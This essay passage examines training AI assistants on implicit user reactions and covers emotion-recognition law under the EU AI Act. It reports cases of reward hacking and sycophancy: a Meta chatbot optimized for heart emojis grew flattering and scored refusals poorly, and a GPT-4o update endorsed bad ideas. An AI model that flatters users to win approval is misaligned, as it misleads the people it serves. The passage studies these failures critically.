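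Developers could limit the damage by comparing reactions only between replies that give the same facts. If two replies both report the cancellation and one also offers a seat at six o'clock, a difference in how users sigh probably reflects the quality of the help. But someone then has to check that the facts are the same, which removes much of the appeal of feedback that takes no extra work to collect.

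### When approval becomes the target

People also like being flattered. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis. Users can press on a reply to leave a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues call this implicit feedback, although leaving a heart is deliberate and smiling usually isn't. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get hearts and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety.

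Giving the hearts a small weight raised the rate of hearts in live use by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight increased, and safety scores fell at both weights. The chatbot became more "positive and bubbly". When it was optimized too strongly for hearts, it also began to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye. The reward model also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were justified, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal.

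In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and began to withdraw it within days. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The update had done well in routine tests and in trials with users, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

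Ma and colleagues point out that people soften their criticism in questionnaires out of politeness, so an unguarded facial reaction could reveal a complaint that a rating hides. But someone who enjoys a compliment may smile before considering whether the advice was sound, while a rating at least gives them a moment to think. Smiles are also far more common than hearts, so the reward model would be better at predicting them, and the language model trained on it would be better at making users smile.

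Developers can avoid most of this by using reactions to find problems instead of to reward replies. If a user sighs after an answer, the assistant could ask what was wrong, or the developer could, with the user's permission, have annotators check the answer. If the answer correctly reported a cancelled flight, the assistant isn't penalized for the sigh. This yields less data than turning every reaction into a reward, but it leaves the judgment to people who know what the answer was.

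### Have users agreed to this?

Someone who speaks to an assistant has agreed to let it process their words, but may not expect it to keep a record of their sighs. Cui and colleagues most fear that a company could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, then use those reactions to infer people's views on sensitive subjects or to make the messages more persuasive. A language model that adjusts its arguments to a listener's facial expressions would be well suited to this misuse.

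Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and its introductory text lists satisfaction as one of the emotions. A system that infers from a smile that someone is satisfied therefore meets the definition, while merely detecting the smile does not.

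Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, for example, a call centre may not use software to track its employees' anger through their voices, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The ban also doesn't cover software that infers emotion from what people type, because text is not biometric data. A developer could therefore detect frustration in a typed chat even where detecting it in a voice would be illegal.

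This means that paid annotators of preference data may have more protection than ordinary users. A developer that used a webcam to infer whether its European annotators were pleased with a reply would probably be inferring emotions at work. Tracking where annotators look, as Chang and colleagues did, is different if nobody infers an emotion from it. Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and anyone who uses it must tell the people they use it on.

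Telling people that their reactions serve as feedback will change how they react. The museum experiment suggests that this need not spoil the signal, since the visitors who knew about the camera were easier to read. But those visitors wanted to train the character well. Cui and colleagues worry about people who would pull faces to manipulate a machine, such as a robot moving through a busy hospital. A user who knows that frowning gets a discount will frown. Once people perform their reactions, it would be simpler to give them a button to press when they choose.

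### When someone says they are fine

A user's voice occasionally contradicts their words on a matter of safety, whereas the discussion so far assumes that it only adds a little to them. For example, a caller who has been crying may tell an assistant, "I'm fine, honestly, just read me the news," and the transcript alone would give no cause for concern.

According to OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the company runs its existing moderation model over a text transcript of what the user and the assistant say, and blocks the assistant's reply if the model finds harmful language. This is a sensible way to catch a spoken request for something dangerous, because the danger is in the words, but it can't catch distress that is only in the voice. The assistant itself receives the sound and might respond to it, although the leading systems in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* often responded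 to the words rather than the voice when the caller was in a quiet state, such as resignation.

Software can detect distress from the voice, though not very accurately. Mazur and colleagues (2025), in the *Annals of Family Medicine*, tested software from the company Kintsugi that checks at least 25 seconds of ordinary speech for signs of depression. It flagged 71% of the people whose answers to a standard questionnaire suggested moderate or severe depression, and 26% of the others. In a clinic where one patient in five is depressed, about 40% of those flagged would be depressed, which could help a doctor decide whom to ask about depression.

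A general assistant has a harder task, because acute distress is rarer among its users. If a detector with the same accuracy were used to detect a state that affects one user in a hundred, it would raise an alarm for more than a quarter of all users, and fewer than 3% of those alarms would be correct. An assistant could not alert a relative or an emergency service on that basis. Even a gentle "You sound upset, do you want to talk about it?" would become tiresome if one user in four heard it.

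The assistant doesn't have to rely on the voice alone, however. A shaky voice means more from someone who mentioned a funeral ten minutes earlier, or who usually sounds cheerful. Combining such evidence would reduce the false alarms, but remembering how a person usually sounds requires a record that many users would rather a company didn't keep. The EU's exception for medical and safety reasons wouldn't help an employer or a school much here, because the Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines and treats general monitoring for stress, burnout or depression as banned.

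Preference data is unlikely to correct an assistant that takes "I'm fine" at face value. An annotator who reads the transcript will see that the user asked for the news and got it. The user, who wanted to be left alone, may well click thumbs up.
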